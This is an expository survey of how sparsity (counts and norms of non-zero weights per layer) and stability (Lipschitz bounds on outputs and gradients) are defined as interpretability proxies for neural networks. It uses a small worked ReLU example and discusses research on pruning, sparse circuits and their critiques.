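# Formal definitions of sparsity and stability as interpretability properties of neural networks

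## Networks, norms and explanations: the terms the definitions use

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to data. Interpretability is, loosely, how well a person can understand why the network produces its outputs. It is hard to measure directly because it depends on the person as well as the network, so researchers have looked for properties of the network alone that could stand in for it. Two that recur in the literature are sparsity and stability. Sparsity means that each layer of the network uses few weights. Stability means that the output, or the gradient of the output with respect to the input, changes little when the input changes little. Neither has a standard formal definition, and the definitions in use are not equivalent.

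### Why formal definitions were sought

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers frequently call a model interpretable without defining the word. To Lipton, the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everyone shared an unwritten definition. Some papers used it to mean transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, while others meant post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction without necessarily revealing the mechanism. Lipton proposed that anyone who claims interpretability should first fix a specific definition and then show that the model meets it.

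Few recent explainability papers formally define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% contained any such definition. These percentages are approximate, because a language model did the counting and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small hand-checked sample, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter much.

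*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its individual decisions are computationally easier to answer. One such question is how few input features would have to change to flip a decision. An algorithm can answer this in polynomial time for a linear classifier. For ReLU networks, the kind described below, the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. This result agrees with the common belief that linear models are easier to explain, but the definition ranks classes of models and does not score individual trained networks.

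Much of the appeal of sparsity and stability is that each assigns a number to a single trained network. It is unclear whether these numbers measure interpretability, so both properties are best read as proxies for it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions that make a model interpretable as an open question.

### A fully connected network and its input gradient

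A fully connected network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and, except in the last layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result. With weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the network computes

f(x) = W_L σ( ⋯ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) ⋯ ).

The entry in row i and column j of a weight matrix is the strength of the connection from unit j of the previous layer to unit i. "Fully connected" means every such connection may exist, though any weight can be zero. Many networks also add a constant vector, the bias, before each nonlinearity. The usual nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

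The example network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases, with

W₁ = [[3, 0], [0, 4]] and W₂ = [1, 1], so that f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂).

At the input (2, 1), the hidden units receive 6 and 4 and pass both values through, so the output is 10. At (2, −1), they receive 6 and −4, the second unit outputs zero, and the output is 6.

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one output with respect to each input feature, at a given input. The chain rule gives it as a product, one factor per step. Multiplication by W contributes W itself. ReLU has derivative 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative, so a layer of ReLUs contributes a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Written as a row, the gradient is

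∇f(x)ᵀ = W_L ⋯ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use the same product and note that only the D matrices depend on x. The input affects the gradient solely by switching units on and off. In the example network there are two units to switch, hence four cases, one for each quadrant of the plane:

| Region | f(x) | Input gradient |
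|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 3x₁ + 4x₂ | (3, 4) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | 3x₁ | (3, 0) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | 4x₂ | (0, 4) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Larger ReLU networks behave in the same way but have many more regions. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) calls the list of which units are on the activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern a linear region. Within a region, the network is a single linear function plus a constant. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also states the converse, that every continuous function built from finitely many linear pieces can be represented by a ReLU network. Without biases, the constants are zero, and scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes this property for bias-free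 networks in general. In the example, doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles the output from 10 to 20.

ReLU has no derivative on the boundary between two regions. Software usually assigns it the value 0 there by convention, which can produce wrong slopes. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. At x = 0 the PyTorch library returns a slope of 2, because both units switch at the same point of a one-dimensional input. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such coincidences are rare, in the sense that the networks with them form a set of measure zero among all possible weights. The example network has none, since its two boundary lines cross only at the origin, as two lines in a plane normally cross at a single point.

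### Norms, dual norms and the Lipschitz constant

A norm assigns a size to a vector. For the vector (5, 0, −12), the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is 17. The ℓ2 or Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is 13, and the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value, is 12. The ℓ0 count, the number of non-zero entries, is 2. It is customarily called a norm too, but it is not a true norm, because doubling a vector doubles every true norm and leaves the count unchanged.

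If a function has gradient g and its input moves by a small step, the output changes, to first order, by the inner product of g with the step. The dual norm of g is the largest value this inner product can take when the step has size at most 1, so it depends on the norm used to measure the step. Suppose g = (5, 0, −12). Under the ℓ∞ norm, each entry of the step can be at most 1 in absolute value, so the largest change comes from moving the first feature up by 1 and the third down by 1. That change is 17, the ℓ1 norm of g, because the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. Under the ℓ1 norm, the absolute values of the entries must sum to at most 1, so the largest change comes from moving only the third feature. That change is 12, the ℓ∞ norm of g, because the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

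For matrices the important quantity is the spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. An example from Pintore and Després shows that it depends on more than the size of the entries. The matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] has spectral norm √2, about 1.41. Removing the minus sign raises the spectral norm to 2, because the two rows now point in the same direction. Both matrices have four non-zero entries whose absolute values sum to 4. In work on sparsity, this sum is called the "ℓ1 norm of a layer" and written ‖W‖₁, but in the literature on stability the same symbol often stands for the largest column sum of absolute values, which is 2 for either matrix.

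The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, since a change in its input never produces a larger change in its output. The function t² has no finite constant on the whole real line, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) allows separate norms for input and output, so the statement that a network "has Lipschitz constant 5" is incomplete without the norms.

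For a differentiable function with a single output, defined on a convex set, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of its gradient on that set. Jordan and Dimakis extend this to functions with corners, including ReLU networks, by using the gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable. Luo shows that the Lipschitz constant of a composed function is at most the product of the constants of its parts, and most bounds for whole networks start from this fact.

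### Saliency maps and accounts of internal computation

A saliency map explains one prediction by scoring each input feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) derives the gradient version for image classifiers. If the class score is linear in the pixels, the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near one image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a linear function whose weights are the entries of the input gradient. Each pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its gradient entry or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across its colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

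Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4% without any training on object positions, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had such training. This suggests that the maps carry information about where the object is, but it does not show faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes.

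An account of internal computation describes which units respond to what, and how the weights combine their outputs, over a whole range of inputs. In the example network, one unit passes on 3x₁ when x₁ is positive, another passes on 4x₂ when x₂ is positive, and the output is their sum. By contrast, the saliency map at (−1, −1) is (0, 0), which is correct for small steps from that point but would leave a reader thinking that neither feature matters.

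Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this for small language models trained on Python code, with as few as one weight in a thousand non-zero. Transformers have a more elaborate layout than fully connected networks, but they also consist largely of weight matrices. The researchers explain the models' behaviour with circuits, in which the nodes are units and each edge is a non-zero weight. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. This let the researchers predict that longer lists would dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did fail on them.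 A saliency map for one prompt would probably not have allowed this prediction.

The case for sparsity rests mostly on accounts of this kind. If every non-zero weight is an edge that needs explaining, fewer weights mean less to explain. Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in dense models of similar accuracy. They rightly call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, since the edges in a small circuit may still be unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights by asking whether a short description could predict, on fresh text, where deleting the weight would change the output. About 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights passed in two sparse models, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones, so sparsity helped a great deal, but most weights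 in the sparse models still failed the test.

The argument for stability comes from saliency maps. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The example network behaves similarly. When x₂ is positive and x₁ moves from just below zero to just above it, the map jumps from (0, 4) to (3, 4) while the output barely changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) reports that small perturbations can cause large changes in feature-importance explanations of deep networks. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) describe input derivatives as inherently unstable and train networks to keep them constant over larger regions. If a map holds only at one exact input, a person can learn little from it about other inputs, even if it is accurate at that one.

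### The sparse linear model as template

Sparsity and stability extend two properties of the sparse linear model, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + ⋯ + θₙxₙ + θ₀ with most of the coefficients equal to zero, to networks with many layers. Sparsity generalises the model's having few nonzero coefficients to read, and stability generalises its having the same coefficients for every input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, argue that a linear regression is interpretable because its inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives the contribution of one input, and the contributions add together. They then let the coefficients depend on the input, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network computes θ(x). Without further conditions, this model is no more interpretable than any other network, so they require θ(x) to vary slowly between neighbouring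 inputs. In the full version, which replaces the raw inputs with learned concepts, they also require the number of terms to be small.

Sparsity and stability generalise only loosely from linear models to deep networks. A zero coefficient in a linear model means that the feature has no effect, but a zero weight in a deep network removes only one connection, and the feature may still reach the output through another. For stability, a limit on how fast the output can change bounds the size of the local coefficients but still lets them differ from place to place. Only a limit on how fast the gradient can change keeps them nearly the same nearby. If that second limit is zero, the network is exactly a linear model.

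The template is also disputed. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that coefficients can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may change sign depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat sparsity as one way a model can discard irrelevant information, and deny that it is a basic ingredient of interpretability. They hold that the structure a model should have depends on what its user can reason about.

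### The definitions in brief

For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and a single output, the main definitions are these.

- Count: each W_l has at most k_l non-zero entries, with a separate limit k_l for each layer.
- Norm: a chosen norm of each W_l is at most t_l, for instance the ℓ1 norm, or a group norm, which adds up the Euclidean lengths of the rows or columns.
- Output stability: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.
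- Gradient stability: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ where the gradient exists.

The two stability conditions also have local versions. *SAFARI* (2022), for example, imposes the gradient condition only within a fixed distance of a given input. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) applies a local Lipschitz condition to the explanation map, which takes each input to an explanation of the network's prediction for it, so the condition also covers explanations that are not gradients.

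## Sparsity as a count of non-zero weights in each layer

The most direct definition of sparsity limits the ℓ0 count of each weight matrix, written ‖W_l‖₀, so that

‖W_l‖₀ ≤ k_l for every layer l.

Dividing a layer's count of non-zero weights by the number of entries in its weight matrix gives the density, which is easier to compare between layers of different widths. Every network meets the definition if the limits on the counts are large enough, so a claim of sparsity should include the limits or the densities.

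### Limits on rows, columns and whole networks

The same number of non-zero weights can be arranged in a matrix in different ways. In a 4 × 4 matrix with four non-zero weights, they may lie on the diagonal, so that each unit receives input from one unit in the previous layer. They may instead fill a single row, so that one unit receives input from all four units and the other three receive none. A limit on the number of non-zero weights in each row can allow the first arrangement and rule out the second, because it caps the number of inputs to each unit. A limit on each column caps the number of units that receive input from any one unit or input feature. If a column is all zeros, the layer does not use the corresponding unit or feature.

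The example network has W₁ = [[3, 0], [0, 4]] and W₂ = [1, 1], which gives these counts:

| Count | W₁ | W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Fullest row | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Fullest column | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

In the example, the whole network has 4 non-zero weights out of 6. W₁ needs at least two, because the function depends on two features and each needs at least one non-zero weight. If every row has at most r non-zero weights, a layer with n rows has at most r × n, and the layer limits add up to a limit on the network. The reverse implications are much weaker, since a network-wide limit allows one layer to stay dense if the others are nearly empty.

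Networks that compute the same function can have different counts. Since ReLU(3x₁) equals ½ReLU(3x₁) + ½ReLU(3x₁), the first hidden unit can be split into two identical units, each with output weight ½. Both layers then have a count of 3, and f is unchanged. A high count therefore does not prove that the function is complicated. The count also does not depend on the size of the non-zero weights. Replacing the two zeros in W₁ with 0.000001 doubles its count to 4 but barely changes the output, so counting weights in practice requires either exact zeros or a threshold.

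### Few weights and few active units

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on a given input, so it counts the non-zero entries of σ(W₁x) instead of those of W₁. In the example network, two hidden units are active at (2, 1), one at (2, −1) and none at (−1, −1), while the weight count stays the same. A layer with no zero weights can also have sparse activations. With W₁ = [[3, 1], [−3, −1]], the two units always receive opposite values, so at most one of them is active.

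The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds a third term, circuit sparsity, for networks in which most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if the individual units are the features, which must be tested for each network. Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as dense because almost all of their weights are non-zero, although these models are also called sparse because they use only some of their weights on each input.

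### Following a prediction by hand

The count is meant partly to capture simulatability. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a person's ability to run a model on a given input, without a computer, and get the correct output. For a fully connected network, the count almost directly gives the number of operations the person must perform. Each non-zero weight requires one multiplication, a unit with m non-zero incoming weights requires m − 1 additions, and each hidden ReLU requires one comparison with zero. The example network takes 4 multiplications, 1 addition and 2 comparisons, or 7 operations. If W₁ had no zeros, the total would be 11.

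Slack and colleagues tested whether people do worse as the number of operations grows. They gave 1,000 online participants worksheets for decision trees, logistic regressions and small fully connected ReLU networks with three units per hidden layer, all classifying simple synthetic data with two, three or five input features. The answers were yes or no, balanced so that guessing would score about 50%. Of 930 attempts at each type of model, participants got 717 right for the trees (77%), 592 for the logistic regressions (64%) and 556 for the networks (60%). Participants were less accurate and took longer as the number of operations grew, and the largest networks were too hard for them.

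These results support a link between the number of operations and human accuracy, but they do not test sparsity in isolation. The number of operations changed with the type of model and the number of inputs, and nobody removed weights from a fixed network. The worksheets also printed zero weights as lines to fill in, so a zero saved the participant little work. The worksheet reproduced for a two-input network has only 18 multiplications.

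For a linear model with one output, the number of features with non-zero coefficients equals the ℓ0 count of its weight matrix. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied this number in experiments with 3,800 participants, who predicted New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Its predictions, after rounding, were the same in every condition. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none.

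The results on catching mistakes were less encouraging. In one test case, the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment, when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the detail on screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. Showing fewer coefficients did not make people better at spotting the error. A small count probably helps people reproduce a prediction, but these results give no sign that it helps them judge whether the prediction is right.

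### Training a network to meet a limit

The simplest way to reach a given count is to delete the weights with the smallest absolute values. Keeping the k largest entries of a matrix by absolute value and zeroing the rest gives the closest matrix, in Euclidean distance, with at most k non-zero entries. However, that matrix may not give the closest function. If W₁ is limited to one non-zero weight, pruning the example network keeps the 4 and deletes the 3, leaving f(x) = ReLU(4x₂). This is a bad choice if x₁ ranges up to 100 and x₂ never exceeds 1. Which weight is deleted also depends on how the network is written. The weights W₁ = [[30, 0], [0, 4]] and W₂ = [0.1, 1] compute the same function as the original network, but pruning W₁ then deletes the 4.

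Pruning after training usually reduces accuracy, so researchers train the remaining weights again, often over several rounds. Gao and colleagues instead prune during training. After every update they keep only the largest weights in each matrix. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix, so the limit applies to each layer separately. They begin with a dense model and tighten the limit over the first half of training. They also keep at least four weights per neuron so that neurons don't become permanently inactive. This minimum made the models slightly less accurate and had no clear effect on interpretability, and they are unsure whether they would use it again.

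A second approach writes the limit into the training problem. The raw count is awkward for gradient methods because it jumps when a weight reaches zero, which is one reason why many researchers penalise the ℓ1 norm instead. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, get round the jump by multiplying the weights by random gates z that can be exactly zero. The training procedure adjusts the probability that each gate is open, and the problem becomes

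minimise the expected loss, subject to E‖z_g‖₀ / (number of gates in g) ≤ ε_g for each group g.

A group can be one layer or the whole network, and ε_g is the largest permitted density. The method assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each limit. The multiplier rises in proportion to the excess while the network is over the limit, and drops to zero as soon as the limit is met. Training then adjusts that group's weights only to improve the model's accuracy.

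The more common alternative, adding a penalty λ‖θ‖₀ to the loss, where θ is all the weights, gives much less control. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained an image classifier with such a penalty, over 80% of the gates stayed open while λ changed by several orders of magnitude, and then the share fell abruptly to below 40%. The constrained version reached the requested density across a wide range of targets. They also point out that, in problems like this one, some densities can be impossible to reach with any value of λ. For fully connected layers, though, they use one gate per input unit, which switches a whole column of the weight matrix on or off. They therefore limit the number of non-zero columns, and the remaining columns can be completely dense.

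Neither method guarantees the best network for a given number of non-zero weights. Mixed-integer programming, which optimises over yes-or-no variables together with ordinary numbers, could do so in principle. Each weight W[i, j] would get a binary variable b[i, j] and the constraint |W[i, j]| ≤ M·b[i, j] for a large constant M, and the binary variables in layer l would sum to at most k_l. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (Ataei, Hasaj and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It uses binary variables for whether each hidden unit is active on each training example and whether each layer is kept, but it penalises the ℓ1 norm of the individual weights instead of counting the non-zero ones.

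The problem is NP-hard, and 1,000 training examples with 64 hidden units already require 64,000 binary variables for the ReLUs alone. Ataei and colleagues consider the method practical for networks of moderate size, which seems optimistic. From the second layer on, their constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown activations, so the programme is not linear as written. Their output layer receives input only from the last hidden layer, and removing a hidden layer also removes all the deeper ones, so a network that loses any hidden layer can only output a constant.

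### One input per unit

SparXnet, from Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, builds a row limit into the architecture. Its prediction is

F(x) = β + Σ_k θ_k f_k(Σ_u W[k, u] x_u),

where each f_k is a separate neural network with one input and one output. Every row of W is the result of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. During training, a temperature setting gradually sharpens the softmax until, ideally, one weight in each row is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Each f_k then depends on a single feature, so a person can plot it as a curve. The example network already has this form, with curves ReLU(3x₁) and ReLU(4x₂).

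A softmax never produces an exact zero. In a test with one real feature and two noise features, the learned weights were about 0.9999995 for the real feature and less than 0.000001 for each noise feature. The strict ℓ0 count of that row is 3, although for practical purposes it is 1. Ledent and Liu acknowledge that the softmax does not always sharpen fully, in which case a curve describes a mixture of features and loses much of its meaning.

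The restriction helps a great deal when only one feature matters. With five noise features, SparXnet's mean squared error on new data was 0.005, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary fully connected network. SparXnet also outperformed the fully connected network on five of six real datasets, which included credit risk and heart disease. But the even simpler logistic regression outperformed SparXnet on four of the six, so these problems may not have needed a neural network. Interpretability depends only on the number of non-zero weights in SparXnet's first layer. The networks that compute the curves can be deep and dense, because each curve shows everything its network does and nobody has to read the weights.

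### A pruned digit classifier

A small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, shows something similar in an ordinary fully connected network. The network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and 26,432 weights, and classified over 95% of test images correctly. The experimenters pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained it again. With 539 weights left, about 2%, it still got 90.5% right. They then drew the whole computation as a graph with 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, but found it hard to learn anything from the graph. Running this network by hand would take 539 multiplications for a typical image, 30 times as many as on the worksheet that Slack and colleagues reproduce.

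Next they left the first layer unpruned. Each unit in that layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image, however many there are. This version kept 95% of its weights and reached 93.5% accuracy, and its last two layers had several times fewer weights than before. The experimenters found it easier to follow. For instance, they noticed that the score for the digit 2 was constant, so the network outputs "2" when the other scores are low enough.

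The network-wide count ranks these two networks in the wrong order, since the one with 95% of its weights non-zero was easier to read than the one with 2%. Layer-wise counts do better, at least for the last two layers. The evidence is weak because the judges had built the graphs themselves and looked at only a few networks, but it suggests that a count is useful only where the reader has to trace weights one by one.

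### The subnetwork behind a behaviour

Almost nobody will run a large network by hand, so for larger models the count is meant to measure how small a part of the network carries out a given behaviour. Gao and colleagues define a behaviour as a set of inputs with a measure of error. Its circuit is the smallest set of units they can find that keeps the error below a target when every other unit is frozen at a fixed value. The circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights between its units. In the example network, one hidden unit and two weights are enough to reproduce f on all inputs where x₂ is negative.

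The circuit's answers depend on the value at which a unit is frozen. Freezing the second hidden unit at zero gives exactly the right answer on those inputs. If x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, freezing the unit at its average of 1 makes every answer too high by 1. Gao and colleagues freeze units at their averages.

Circuits in the sparse models were on average 16 times smaller than those in the dense models across 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing between two closing brackets. The models were equally good at predicting code in general, so the sparse models did not have smaller circuits just because they were worse models. Freezing only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

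A network can be hard to read even when its circuits are small. The main components of the circuit that closes quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Those of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide them. They spent about a day on each circuit they explained, and chose ones that looked simple. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense models with similar ability.

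Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid choosing tasks in advance by testing individual weights. A language model writes a short description of the positions in the text where each weight matters, and they then restore the deleted weight only at those positions. The weight passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost accuracy on new text, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the description covers no more than half of all positions. Their cleanest comparison is between a sparse model and a dense model that share an architecture and training text. The pass rate was about 10% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Replacing the language model that wrote the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change how the models ranked.

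In one of their examples, sparsity adds detail to a neuron's label. The neuron, from Gao and colleagues' model, responds to numbers and has only nine non-zero input weights. Different weights handle one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction missing from the label "detects numbers". However, the test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Doubts about the circuits

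In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) raises the most serious challenge to the circuit results. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main finding, although the advantage of sparse models was small and inconsistent on one of three tasks. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 units. If the search can find a circuit for something the model had no reason to learn, finding a small circuit is weak evidence about what the model does.

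Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to pick the pronoun that matched the first. In all the sentences used for the search, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times. Many of the resulting circuits were small and readable but misrepresented the model. They failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time.

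Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training, which seems right. Drori also froze units at zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages and may have made the problem worse. The objection counts against circuit size as a measure of interpretability, but not against the ℓ0 count itself, because counting the non-zero weights of a whole network requires no search.

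Sparse training may also be less necessary than it appears. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits directly on a language model's neurons and find them as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. If this holds widely, small circuits can exist in networks with many non-zero weights.

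In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report a "catastrophic interpretability collapse" under sparsification, which looks like the opposite of the benefit that Gao and colleagues found. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units to an image model and reduced the number of units that could be active at once from 500 to 50. By the end, 34% of the units almost never became active on one dataset of simple shapes, and 63% on another. More training did not reactivate them.

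This is activation sparsity, which Roy and colleagues write that they deliberately chose over weight pruning. Their result is therefore not direct evidence about networks with few non-zero weights. Its meaning for interpretability is also debatable, since a unit that never activates is one less thing to explain. A better measure is the number of units that track a single property of the image, such as its shape or colour. That number fell from 905 to 328 on the second dataset. For the first dataset, their tables are inconsistent about whether 1,188 is the number at the start or the end of the process.

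The transformers from Gao and colleagues had sparse activations as well as sparse weights, since training kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. The 16-fold difference therefore comes from combining very sparse weights with mildly sparse activations, and limiting ‖W_l‖₀ alone might achieve less.

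### From transformers to fully connected networks

The per-weight results should carry over best to fully connected networks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took their weights from the transformers' MLP layers, which are small fully connected networks applied separately at each text position. The training method carries over too, since keeping the largest entries works for any matrix. The ratio of 16 is harder to transfer because the circuits that Gao and colleagues describe rely on attention, which multiplies activations by one another and moves information between positions. A fully connected network has no equivalent. Their results give no reason to expect the same ratio in, say, a medical classifier with 30 inputs.

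The number of non-zero weights reflects the length of the computation better in fully connected networks, where each weight takes part in one multiplication per input. A transformer uses the same weight at every position, and a convolutional network uses it at every location in an image. The MNIST experiments also included a convolutional network pruned to 187 weights. Its graph for a single digit had 1,659 vertices, far more than the entire graph of the fully connected network with 539 weights.

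In any of these architectures, the count is a weaker measure of sparsity when the network is deeper. If every row has at most r non-zero weights, the number of paths from the inputs to one output can reach r^L in a network with L layers. With two non-zero weights per row and ten layers, there can be 1,024 paths, each from a different input. Very sparse layers can therefore still produce a dense input gradient.

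## Sparsity measured by ℓ1, group and other norms

Unlike the ℓ0 count, a norm changes gradually with the weights, which makes it easier to use in training. The definition of layer-wise sparsity keeps its form, with a norm in place of the count:

‖W_l‖ ≤ t_l for every layer l.

The most common choice is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the example network, ‖W₁‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 and ‖W₂‖₁ = 1 + 1 = 2.

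A group norm adds up the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows or columns. For W₁ = [[3, 0], [0, 4]], the ℓ1 norm and the row group norm are both 3 + 4 = 7. Moving both weights into the first row, as in [[3, 4], [0, 0]], leaves the ℓ1 norm at 7 but lowers the row group norm to 5. A group norm is therefore lower when the weights are concentrated in a few rows, or in a few columns for the column version.

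For p between 0 and 1, the ℓp quasi-norm of a matrix is (Σ|w|ᵖ)^(1/p), where the sum runs over all entries w. The sum Σ|w|ᵖ approaches the ℓ0 count as p approaches zero. For W₁, the sum is 3.73 at p = ½ and 2.26 at p = 0.1, while the count is 2. The quasi-norm is not a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality. At p = ½, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum has size 4.

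### Why an ℓ1 penalty produces zeros

The link between the ℓ1 norm and sparsity comes from linear models. Suppose the two coefficients of a linear model must satisfy 3θ₁ + 4θ₂ = 12, which is a line in the plane. The pairs with |θ₁| + |θ₂| ≤ t form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As t grows from zero, the diamond first touches the line at the corner (0, 3), so the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm uses only one feature. The pairs with Euclidean length at most t form a disc, which first touches the line at (1.44, 1.92), where both coefficients are non-zero.

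*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this picture for any number of dimensions, but notes that it is an intuition and not a proof. Proofs exist for particular settings. For example, with many random sets of measurements, minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers a vector of length m with k non-zero entries from on the order of k log(m/k) measurements, often far fewer than m.

An ℓ1 penalty also sets small coefficients to exactly zero. Suppose a coefficient would take the value a without a penalty. Minimising ½(θ − a)² + λ|θ| over θ moves it towards zero by λ, or sets it to exactly zero if |a| ≤ λ. A squared penalty, ½λθ², instead gives a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is. With a = 0.5 and λ = 1, the ℓ1 penalty gives 0 and the squared penalty gives 0.25.

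These zeros come from the minimisation, since a bound on the ℓ1 norm does not produce them by itself. A 10 × 10 matrix in which every entry is 0.07 has an ℓ1 norm of 7, the same as W₁, and no zeros. Limiting the ℓ1 norm to t guarantees only that at most t/ε entries have absolute value ε or more, so a matrix with ℓ1 norm 7 can have up to 70 weights of size 0.1. An extremely sparse matrix can also have a large ℓ1 norm, for example if its only non-zero weight is 1,000.

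Minimising a norm penalty may still leave small non-zero weights in a neural network, because gradient steps rarely land exactly on zero. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) describes methods that use a penalty to shrink the weights and then prune the small ones in a separate step. In these methods, the penalty mainly prepares the network for pruning, which determines the final number of non-zero weights.

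### Connections, units and inputs

For someone reading a network, the choice of norm decides what there is less of:

| Norm | What it can set to zero | Effect for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm or ℓp quasi-norm | Single weights | Fewer connections |
| Row group norm | All weights into a unit | Fewer units in this layer |
| Column group norm of W₁ | All weights from an input feature | Fewer inputs |
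| Column group norm of a later layer | All weights out of a unit | Fewer units in the layer before |

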